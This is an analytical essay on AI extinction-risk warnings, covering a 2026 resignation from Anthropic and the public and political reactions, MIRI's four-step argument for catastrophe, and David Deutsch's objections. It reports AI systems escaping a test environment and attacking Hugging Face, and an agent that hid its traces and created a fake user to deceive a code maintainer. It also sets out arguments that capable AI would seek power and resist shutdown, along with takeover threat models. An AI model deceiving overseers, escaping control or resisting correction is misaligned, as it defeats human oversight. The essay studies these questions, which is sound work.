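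In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit near Boston, published an open letter that thousands of researchers eventually signed. It called for work on making AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. The mild wording let researchers who thought Hawking's fear absurd sign alongside him. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and by July it had awarded about $7 million in grants to 37 research projects, so scientists could now be paid to work on the problem.

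Some of the people most worried about AI began building it. Sam Altman helped to found OpenAI in December 2015, ten months after writing that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2017 OpenAI received $30 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away much of the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2021 a group that included Dario Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which they presented as the more cautious company.

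Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined this growth in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that several overlapping groups merged into one community with its own way of deciding what counts as knowledge. The groups included effective altruists, who try to do the most good per dollar, and longtermists, who give great weight to future generations. The authors study four ways the community recruits people and produces claims: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, technical research, and prize competitions. These support one another. For example, a student might read a forum, follow its career advice, win a grant and publish research, which the forum then discusses and forecasters use.

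In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15%, assuming that AGI arrived by 2070. It offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that would substantially change its estimates in either direction. FTX collapsed before the fund could pay, and Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest instead. A prize for changing the funder's mind is an unusually open invitation to critics, but the funder also chose the question and judged the answers, so a critic who thought such percentages meaningless had little to gain by entering.

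Ahmed and colleagues give good reason not to count agreement within this community as many independent opinions. They do not show that the opinions are false, since a field studying a real danger would also need forums, grants and careers. Their account also explains Hinton and Bengio less well, because both had made their names in mainstream machine learning decades before they began to worry.

For years much of the field also avoided the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a strategy of long blog posts and closed-door meetings, based partly on the fear that publicity might set off a race to build superintelligence.

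### From the 2023 letters to the summer of 2026

That period ended when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. An open letter in March 2023 warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and asked for a six-month pause. Its signers included Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company in July. Hinton left Google in May to speak freely about the danger, and the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement at the end of that month.

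Governments responded faster than they had to any earlier warning. In November 2023 Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test such models.

A political reaction against AI safety rules came in 2024. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers who spent over $100 million training a model to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Meta, OpenAI, venture investors and several Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The Republican platform that summer promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and President Trump repealed it on his first day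 back in office. At the next large summit, in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. It expanded the argument of the 2023 TIME article to book length and became a bestseller, but it did not change policy.

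In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who ran a small AI company, posted an essay on X called "Something Big Is Happening". He compared the moment to the weeks before Covid-19 closed offices and schools, and wrote that AI could now do the technical part of his job. The essay drew tens of millions of views. It was mainly about work, and it advised readers to save money and learn to use the best models. In the same month Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team and warned that "the world is in peril", but far fewer people saw his warning.

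By May, new models with strong hacking abilities had made AI safety much more visible in Washington, and American and Chinese leaders had discussed it in Beijing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. Some of the anger had turned violent in April, with an attack on Altman's home.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had escaped from a secure test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development. The signatories included co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. People also protested against data centres across the United States that month, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*.

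### September 2026, day by day

On Monday 7 September, Pachocki warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI had just released its GPT-6 Astra model.

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, for about three years, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that those who develop AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

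In that second sentence, Coxon reports what other people believe, uses the word "could" and gives no probability. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but not fake. Coxon argued that researchers saw the hazards and continued because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He thought private companies should not make this decision alone.

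Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote of the chance that AI would kill all humans, and he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Some accounts date the reply to the same night and others to the next day. According to the timestamps encoded in X's post IDs, Coxon posted at 00:04 UTC on Wednesday 9 September and Hubinger replied about 83 minutes later, when it was still Tuesday evening in America.

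Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years" and that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) summed up the three men's view as a warning that AI could destroy humanity "this decade". That matches Coxon's statement, but Hubinger's estimate covered the period to 2036. Hubinger also called the risk from existing models "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026). That qualification was less widely reported than his estimate.

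**Wednesday 9 September.** Coxon told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still held shares in OpenAI. He said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat a competitor, though he expected competitive pressure to lead to that. He also called the word "doom" "kind of silly".

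That evening Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton on the BBC's *Newsnight* about Hubinger's estimate. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," Hinton said. "But nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate." Derbyshire replied "Wow. Oh my god", as Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Hinton had previously put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, so his view had not changed. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026) quotes both sentences, but its summary has him telling the BBC that the probability is over 10%, which presents a guarded comment on Hubinger's estimate as a separate estimate of his own.

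On Thursday 10 September, Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually enough to be made safe, wrote that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He announced that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's non-profit arm, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Politicians had also begun to respond. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was promoting a bill to ban superintelligent AI, and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

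The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the prediction the same day but defended Coxon, who had made it. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote that people were spreading falsehoods about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus valued the thread as testimony about what people inside the companies think, but considered other parts of it only speculation. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon never told the public what to do. Coxon had written mostly for his former colleagues, whom he asked to consider calling for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work.

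On Saturday 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down and Altman and Musk echoed him, so the news was no longer about one man's resignation.

On Monday 14 September, share prices fell. Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, urged governments and companies to rein in AI, which he said posed "unprecedented risks", and Microsoft published a code of conduct under which AI should remain subordinate to humanity. President Trump responded with six posts on Truth Social. He wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and called himself "the Hoax Buster". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he compared the idea to the Russia investigation and to global warming, and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

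Trump also telephoned a technology conference in Los Angeles. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, took the call on stage, and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, had already blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that he and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the latest wave was a coordinated "psyop" before the elections.

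Two days later Hinton addressed a briefing for senators at the Capitol.

### From "hoax" to accord

On 29 September, fifteen days after the hoax posts, Trump stood outside the West Wing with the heads of AI companies, including Amodei. Six companies had signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that an executive order of the same day directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", so the official American term now covers simple systems such as spam filters as well as machines more intelligent than any person.

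The accord is far weaker than what those who raised the alarm had called for. Nobody who signed it agreed to slow down, and the companies had asked for stronger rules than the president gave them. Still, the government had treated the danger as invented and was now asking companies to audit for it. On 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

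Outside pressure continued in October, when some 400 scientists, including Hinton, called for a global body to contain AI, according to *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026). Candidates who backed regulation did well in the November elections, judging by a headline in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. On 18 November more than a thousand people, including Nobel laureates, began signing a statement on the risks Anthropic was taking. The company still raised over $81 billion in its initial public offering the next day, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

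By then Trump had stopped denying that AI posed a danger, but he disagreed about how to deal with it. Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

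### Why this warning spread

Little in Coxon's post was new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements over safety since 2023, most of them by better-known people. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 with a post saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which drew 6.1 million views. Sharma's post drew about 1 million views in its first two days. Coxon's passed 150 million in its first two days, about 25 times as many as Leike's.

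X counts a view each time it shows someone a post, so one person can account for several views, and a view does not imply agreement. Lichtenberg overlooks this in treating the total as 100 million accounts declaring that the subject has become respectable. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reproduces Coxon's post when it had 70 million views and 87,500 reposts, or one repost for every 800 views. Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts for its million views, or one for every 200. Sharing rates usually fall as a post travels beyond the author's followers, so the comparison does not prove that Coxon's post was weaker, but it is evidence against the idea that his words were uniquely compelling. The difference between the two posts probably lay more in how many people Coxon's reached and what was already on their minds.

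Lichtenberg's main explanation is anger over data centres. Hinton spoke in 2023, when nobody outside the industry had a related grievance, and Leike spoke before organised opposition had grown. American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. This explanation fits Hinton and Leike better than it fits "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared in the month of the national protests with over a thousand signatories and had far less effect. Objecting to higher electricity bills does not make people fear extinction, though it may make them readier to believe the worst of an AI company.

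Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, puts more weight on what AI had recently done. He writes that earlier warnings had failed to spread, and that the public became more receptive after the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. In 2023 readers had to imagine a machine escaping its makers, but by September 2026 one had done so on a small scale. The staff letter again limits this explanation, because it came twelve days after the Hugging Face attack without causing similar alarm. But the mathematical result and Astra came after the letter. The staff also asked for a policy mechanism in language that few people outside the industry would repeat, whereas Coxon wrote that people were gambling with our lives.

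Newport found the replies from current employees more shocking than the resignation. Axios thought Hubinger's post made the story far more explosive, although many readers took the post for a blunder or for marketing before the share sale. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but Hubinger added a number, a period of ten years and an admission that his company had no plan, all in plain English. Because he replied within an hour and a half, the view counts do not distinguish his effect from Coxon's.

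Publicity helped too. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before he posted, and a former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon also told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to spread the post, which he considers normal practice. He sees this as opportunism rather than conspiracy, because nobody involved seems to have expected what followed. This explanation is more plausible than Sacks's "psyop". Advocates had promoted many earlier warnings in the same way, and they would presumably have reached 150 million views sooner if they had known how. The approaching elections gave politicians a reason to join in, but that better explains the reaction on the second day than the initial attention.

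Some of the difference may be luck. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on the "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more people hear it, so more people repeat it. An experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) suggests how much chance can affect such a process. They let some 14,000 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Part of this audience was divided into eight groups, each of which could see only its own download counts. The hits differed from group to group. The best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely succeeded, but almost any other result was possible. If alarming posts behave like songs, then rising fear made it likely that some warning would spread widely in 2026, and Coxon's was the one that did because of an early push.

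That reading fits the comparisons better than any single cause does, although one episode cannot confirm it. Amodei's call for a slowdown and Trump's posts later kept the story alive, and both would have been news whoever had set them off. Kuran and Sunstein's mechanism works equally well for true and false claims, so the size of the audience is no evidence about the danger. Someone who already knew Hinton's odds learned little from the 150 million views. The new information was that the head of alignment science at a leading company thought much the same and said the company had no plan.

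## The case for saying that catastrophe is near

People who warn that general AI will soon bring catastrophe have to show both that the danger is real and that they are right to announce it bluntly. Many who share their fear think it unwise to be so blunt.

### The argument for the danger

Outside Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the fullest statement of the danger is MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), which the two wrote with four co-authors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Slightly rearranged, the argument has four steps:

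1. Developers will soon build AI that is far more capable than any human.
2. Training does not reliably fix what such a system will pursue.
3. Almost any goal gives a capable system reason to gain power and resist correction.
4. The first serious failure may be final, because people could not take back control.

MIRI sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, started without human game records and surpassed every human player in three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips. Go is a favourable example because its rules are fixed and a program can play itself millions of times, while a scientist must wait for experiments. MIRI grants that experiments would slow an AI down, but expects one that thinks very fast to need fewer of them.

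AI can also speed up research on AI, as Good foresaw. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, wrote that full automation of this research could be several months or several years away. He thought the field might then make more algorithmic progress in six months than it had in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, but he called the evidence for such an acceleration "very uncertain". By November, in the podcast interview Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he changed his mind partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

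The claim about training goes further than Wiener, who feared that people would give a machine a badly chosen goal, a problem researchers now call outer alignment. MIRI thinks the more basic difficulty is inner alignment, or getting any chosen goal into the system at all. Engineers write a learning algorithm, which adjusts the network until its outputs score well. They can check the outputs but have no dependable way to check what the system is aiming at. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people only for passing on their genes but produced people who love junk food. Yudkowsky and Soares's book adds the examples of contraception and monasteries.

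Hinton and Christiano raised the same worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped to invent and which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Hinton said that producing answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports an example Christiano gave there. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid its traces and created a false user to vouch for the request. The incident is good evidence that a trained system may deceive people to finish a task, but weaker evidence for the kind of lasting private goal that MIRI fears, because the agent was working on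 the challenge it had been set.

An AI with goals could seek power without malice or an instinct for survival. The chess program Stockfish captures pieces because that helps it win. Similarly, an AI with a long task will usually do better with more resources, and it cannot finish if somebody switches it off or gives it a different goal. Hinton also expects AI systems to develop the subgoals of gaining power and preserving themselves, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. A system that did one small job and stopped would have little reason to behave this way. MIRI replies that customers want AI for long and difficult projects, which require the same persistence that makes a system hard to stop.

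Engineers normally make a technology safe by letting it fail and repairing it. MIRI argues that this stops working once an AI system is able to take over, because even an unsafe system may behave well until it has that opportunity. The real test would come on what MIRI calls the "first critical try". MIRI pictures the system that people would face then as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, fast enough to do almost two centuries of thinking in a week. Hinton compared human supervision of such a system to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult.

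### Who accepts which step

| | Superhuman AI soon | Training leaves goals unreliable | Reason to gain power | Failure may be final | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Possible within a year or two (2025) | Very likely | Very likely | Almost certain | MIRI's leadership: extinction above 90% without a drastic policy response |
| Hinton | Closer than he used to think | Yes | Yes | Likely | 10% "not unreasonable" |
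| Christiano | One in three within a year at the current pace | No current method has better than even odds | A real possibility | Expected, if alignment does not improve first | Takeover: 4% in one year, 15% in three (September) |
| Hubinger | Within the decade, by implication | No plan yet, and "not clearly on track" | Not stated in September | Not stated in September | Extinction above 10% within a decade |
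| Coxon | Companies are "racing" to it | Safety work inadequate | Not stated in September | Not stated in September | None |

These estimates do not all refer to the same event. Hubinger meant the death of all humans. Christiano meant an AI takeover. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him defining this as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks many people would probably die, but he would count it as a takeover even if nobody did.

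The conditions differ too. In Toronto, Christiano called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip", but only if development goes as fast as possible. A week later he told Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin's headline gave this as "about 10%", although Christiano had only said that the risk was closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano's September figure of 4% fits that statement quite well, since 4% is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%.

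Christiano was known as the hopeful counterpart to Yudkowsky, so people in the field take his alarm especially seriously. But Fortune (2023) had already quoted him giving perhaps "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Much of what changed by 2026 was how soon he expected that to happen. AI forecasters have their poorest record on timing. Hinton admits that his 2016 prediction that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years was too early by a factor of about three.

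### The argument for saying it plainly

In a passage of his resignation post that Axios reproduced, Coxon accused senior people in AI of expressing fear in private while they "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". If that is true, the public is bearing a risk that the best-informed people have described only to each other. A surgeon who tells colleagues that an operation kills one patient in ten should not tell the patient only that it "carries some risk", because the patient is entitled to hear the estimate even if it may be wrong.

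Some evidence supports Coxon's account. Krueger, a professor of machine learning in Montreal, told Canada's parliament that extinction was a taboo subject for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Christiano, in reply to readers' questions under his September statement, confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement for departing staff, which restricted criticism of the company, and that he had never addressed this in public. Some readers also noted that he had softened the statement because he was now a director.

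Softening a warning can make it less believable, because listeners who cannot judge an argument will judge the speaker's tone. An executive who calmly mentions a one-in-ten chance of extinction between two product announcements gives the audience a fair reason to think the executive does not mean it. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a split among people who work on AI safety over how bluntly to speak. Moderates believe that careful wording keeps them on good terms with companies and governments. MIRI believes that the public is tired of polished messages and might act on a clear one. When Alexander asked why anyone should fund MIRI, the answer was "moral clarity". He observes that each camp says what it honestly believes and also happens to think its own style is better publicity.

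Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* that many people make a mistake by waiting for clearer evidence before they raise an alarm. He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Each student tried to look calm and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

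Yudkowsky argued that there would never be a fire alarm for AGI, because every sign of its approach would be "arguable". A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, but it creates common knowledge, so people can leave without looking foolish.

Yudkowsky did not expect experts to give warning either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he ran the first one three years later. At a conference where prominent researchers agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One predicted that programs would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in which the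 program works out what a pronoun refers to. Programs reached about 90% in 2019, soon after the two years were up.

The Wright and Fermi examples are hand-picked, and Herbert Simon erred in the other direction in 1957, when he predicted success in computer chess too early. The Wright and Fermi examples still show that an expert's feeling that something is remote is weak evidence of when it will arrive.

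The summer of 2026 fits the essay fairly well. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for the book's first anniversary, that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May. The company disclosed this only at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that it was worse than the first announcements had implied. September fits less well. Coxon's post and Hubinger's reply served partly as a fire alarm, since senators could now call the danger frightening without being the only ones to do so. But they did not create agreement that it was time to act, and within a week the president was calling the danger a hoax.

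The essay gives a good reason not to wait for certainty. But readers cannot use it to judge how much evidence is enough, and a person frightened of something harmless could make the same argument.

The last argument for speaking out is that people can still prevent the outcome. The prediction applies only "if anyone builds it", and MIRI's figure of 90% assumes that governments do not respond aggressively. MIRI wants them to prepare an "off switch", meaning the ability to find and shut down advanced AI projects, and then to halt work on superintelligence worldwide. The prediction would fail if somebody built a superintelligence with methods like today's and people remained safe and in charge, but not if governments halted the work and everyone lived. Someone who warns of a disaster in order to prevent it therefore has to accept looking foolish if the warning is heeded. The argument does assume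 that fear will lead the public to press for restraint, which is a separate question.

### The charge of overconfidence

Critics of the book often object more to its certainty than to the idea that AI is dangerous. Kraus (2025), for example, titled a review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Some arithmetic supports the objection. If the conclusion needs all four steps, someone must be about 97% sure of each step, assuming the earlier ones hold, to be 90% sure of the conclusion. Someone who is 80% sure of each should put the chance of catastrophe at 41%.

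MIRI replies that not knowing the details does not make good and bad outcomes equally likely. A lottery player does not know which number will come up but should still expect to lose. MIRI says that most goals an AI could have would leave no room for people, so a bad outcome is more likely. This is a sound answer to anyone who treats ignorance as a 50% chance. It is less convincing as an argument for a 90% chance of catastrophe, because developers do not draw an AI's goals at random from all possible goals. They train it on human writing and select for behaviour they want, and the two sides disagree about how much that changes the odds.

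Alexander sees another weak point in the book's takeover story, in which an AI called Sable becomes dangerous almost at once. An invented technique makes Sable much more intelligent when it runs on more chips. Alexander expects many competing systems to improve over several years, which would give people a chance to catch and study early failures, and so to get a good deal of practice before the "first critical try". He writes that he has argued with Yudkowsky and Soares about this before and still does not understand why they expect such a sudden change.

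So the objection succeeds against the flat claim that "everyone dies", but it is much weaker against the warnings from Hinton, Hubinger and Christiano, who all gave probabilities. A person who is only 56% sure of each of the four steps still arrives at about a 10% chance that all four happen. Alexander, whose own estimate of doom is below 25%, finds it hard to get the chance of the worst case within ten years below 5 to 10%. For comparison, American nuclear regulators aim to keep the yearly chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000.

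Researchers who warn of catastrophe should also be plain about their doubts. Christiano said that his September figures were subjective beliefs and were not based on a model. Hinton has given 10% as a reasonable figure for governments to use, but in April 2024 he said that he thought the risk was above 50%. He explained that he had lowered the figure to allow for the views of less worried colleagues. Listeners need that explanation as much as the number, and they need reporters to keep such qualifications. According to the subtitle of Wells's article, a top researcher says that AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely reason that most people in the room would die, but the most likely of many causes can still have a probability well under 50%.

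### Warning about AI while building it

Newport found it intolerable that a senior Anthropic employee could say the technology might kill everyone while the company kept developing it. Many readers felt that a person who believed this would stop working on it.

The usual defence, which Coxon reported, is that anyone who stops only hands the lead to a competitor. A safety researcher who stays may at least catch a fault. Christiano gave a similar reason for joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit arm. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. He added that he owned no OpenAI shares and that joining was not an endorsement.

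Speaking as a private citizen in November, he also said that companies should stop improving their training algorithms "right now", because "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got far enough into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic to copy most of that work. He argued that if the companies later slowed down for safety, a thief could race ahead, and that better security might take six to twelve months. He admitted that few people shared this view, but thought a pause reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed to it.

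Everyone in the race can use this defence, and the race continues because they do. Some of the harshest criticism came from people who share Christiano's fears. One commenter on his statement resigned from Constellation, a research centre for AI safety, and wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including the commenter and Christiano, to behave in "low-integrity ways". MIRI says that the industry's alignment work often seems to serve as a "fig leaf" against regulation. The defence is reasonable for someone who mainly works to find and limit dangers and says openly what ought to stop, but it is much weaker for someone who works to make the models more capable, as Coxon did until he left. In either case, the speaker's conduct and standing have no bearing on what the machines will do.

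Hubinger's statement that existing models pose a low risk is consistent with his warning, because the two estimates concern different systems. Suppose that today's models carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the next year. Suppose also, as Christiano does, that superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving in that year, and that people would lose control of it three times in ten. The risk for the year is then about 10%, and nearly all of it comes from systems that do not exist yet. Hinton makes the same point by comparing current AI to a cute tiger cub.

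MIRI's argument implies that the risk is low at first, because MIRI thinks many of the worst alignment problems do not appear until a system is capable enough to be dangerous. The position is consistent, but it means that years of good behaviour by weaker models would give MIRI little reason to lower its estimate. Christiano's view depends more on how current models behave. He cites recent incidents as a sign that the danger is more than theoretical, so he would have reason to worry less if such incidents became rarer as models grew more capable.

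## The case that the prediction is mistaken

Scott Alexander accepts much of MIRI's argument but disputes its certainty. Other critics think the argument itself is wrong. Some of their objections are about what machines cannot do, and the results of 2026 tested those. Others are about what a machine would want and whether people could stop it, and mathematical proofs cannot settle those questions.

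### Deutsch on the growth of knowledge

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, makes the most far-reaching objection. He relies on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that knowledge grows by people guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, never by extracting theories from data.

Deutsch told Walker in *Against Bayesianism* that nobody can predict the future of civilisation, even in principle, because it depends on knowledge people do not yet have. Someone forecasting energy production in 1900 could not have included nuclear power. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity, and foreseeing the later discoveries would have required already having that knowledge. Deutsch therefore separates prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which does not. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt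 will hit the Earth, but Deutsch thinks nobody can calculate the chance of existential catastrophe within a century, which Toby Ord puts at one in six. He thinks such figures should not guide policy.

Deutsch's rule works well against dated forecasts and precise percentages. It is weaker against MIRI's main claim, which applies only if somebody builds a superintelligence. Walker later brought Deutsch together with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, where Deutsch called it reasonable to discuss "what will happen if somebody makes a computer that does so and so". The rule also applies to reassuring predictions. In the same conversation Deutsch guessed that AGI was a very long way off and called the fear of doom a passing fashion, and both are guesses about future knowledge.

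Deutsch also holds that problems are soluble. In a passage on optimism in New York Moves, he argues that if the laws of physics permit something, only ignorance can stop people from achieving it. He told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that all evils come from a lack of knowledge. On this view, slowing research is itself dangerous. Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that contains a few black ones, each fatal to civilisation. Deutsch told Walker that the comparison fails because every white ball reduces the number of black ones. Fundamental knowledge, he argued, protects people even from dangers they have not yet discovered. He said that too much science had never destroyed a civilisation, and that a little more knowledge would have saved earlier ones destroyed by plague, famine and changes of climate.

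That record is less reassuring than it sounds, because a civilisation needs a great deal of science before it can use it to destroy itself. Ours is nearly the only one to have reached that point, and it has had nuclear weapons for about eighty years. The passage on optimism also attributes failure to not knowing enough "in time", and most of the dispute about AI is over timing. Yudkowsky accepts that people might eventually learn to make superhuman AI safe, but thinks the machines will come first. Deutsch's principle implies that a solution exists, but gives no reason to expect it before the danger. If he is right that future knowledge is unpredictable, nobody can predict which will arrive first.

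### Whether an AGI would be a person

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) uses "thinking" only for processes that create explanations, and argues that anything able to do this is a person, whatever it is made of. Programmers improve a chess engine by restricting its search more and more tightly to moves that serve a fixed goal. An AGI could instead play for the most interesting position, invent a new game or refuse to play. Deutsch adds that restricting creativity to one obsessive goal makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, so a mind devoted to making paperclips would get stuck long before it transformed the planet.

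He writes that AGIs "could be very dangerous—exactly as humans are", and he told Walker that the most plausible catastrophe was a slave revolt by machines that people had forced to work. His remedy is to give them full rights and a place in an open society, where people have no inherent tendency to violence. He also denies that an AGI would be as far beyond people as people are beyond insects. Any universal computer can run any computation that another can, so a human brain with enough speed and memory can think anything an AGI can, and technology can supply both.

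The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2022) answered this argument in the comments under his blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*. He argued that even if people could eventually understand anything, they have plenty of shortcomings now, which robots with superior weapons could exploit. By Deutsch's logic, he wrote, he could not possibly lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen. A reader objected that Deutsch had never claimed that robots could not wipe out humanity, which is a fair defence of the 2019 essay. But in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch wrote that universality rules out Vinge's idea that the human era will end, because "in every important sense, humans and AIs will never be other than equal". Häggström's reply refutes that claim, because the power to win a war is one important sense in which they could be unequal. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel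 also doubted that universality makes humans and AIs equal, because people cannot easily expand the speed and memory of their brains.

Deutsch's account of prehistory also weakens the hope that people could reason with an AGI. He says that prehistoric people had our full mental potential but were "monstrously inhuman in the actual content of their thoughts", and that they stayed much the same for hundreds of thousands of years. So the ability to create explanations does not make a mind decent, and much depends on upbringing. The Deep Dish, a blog, uses Deutsch's ideas to argue that a mind more advanced than ours would also be morally superior. It concedes that creative human beings built factory farms, but does not explain why a young AI would not do serious damage before it became wise.

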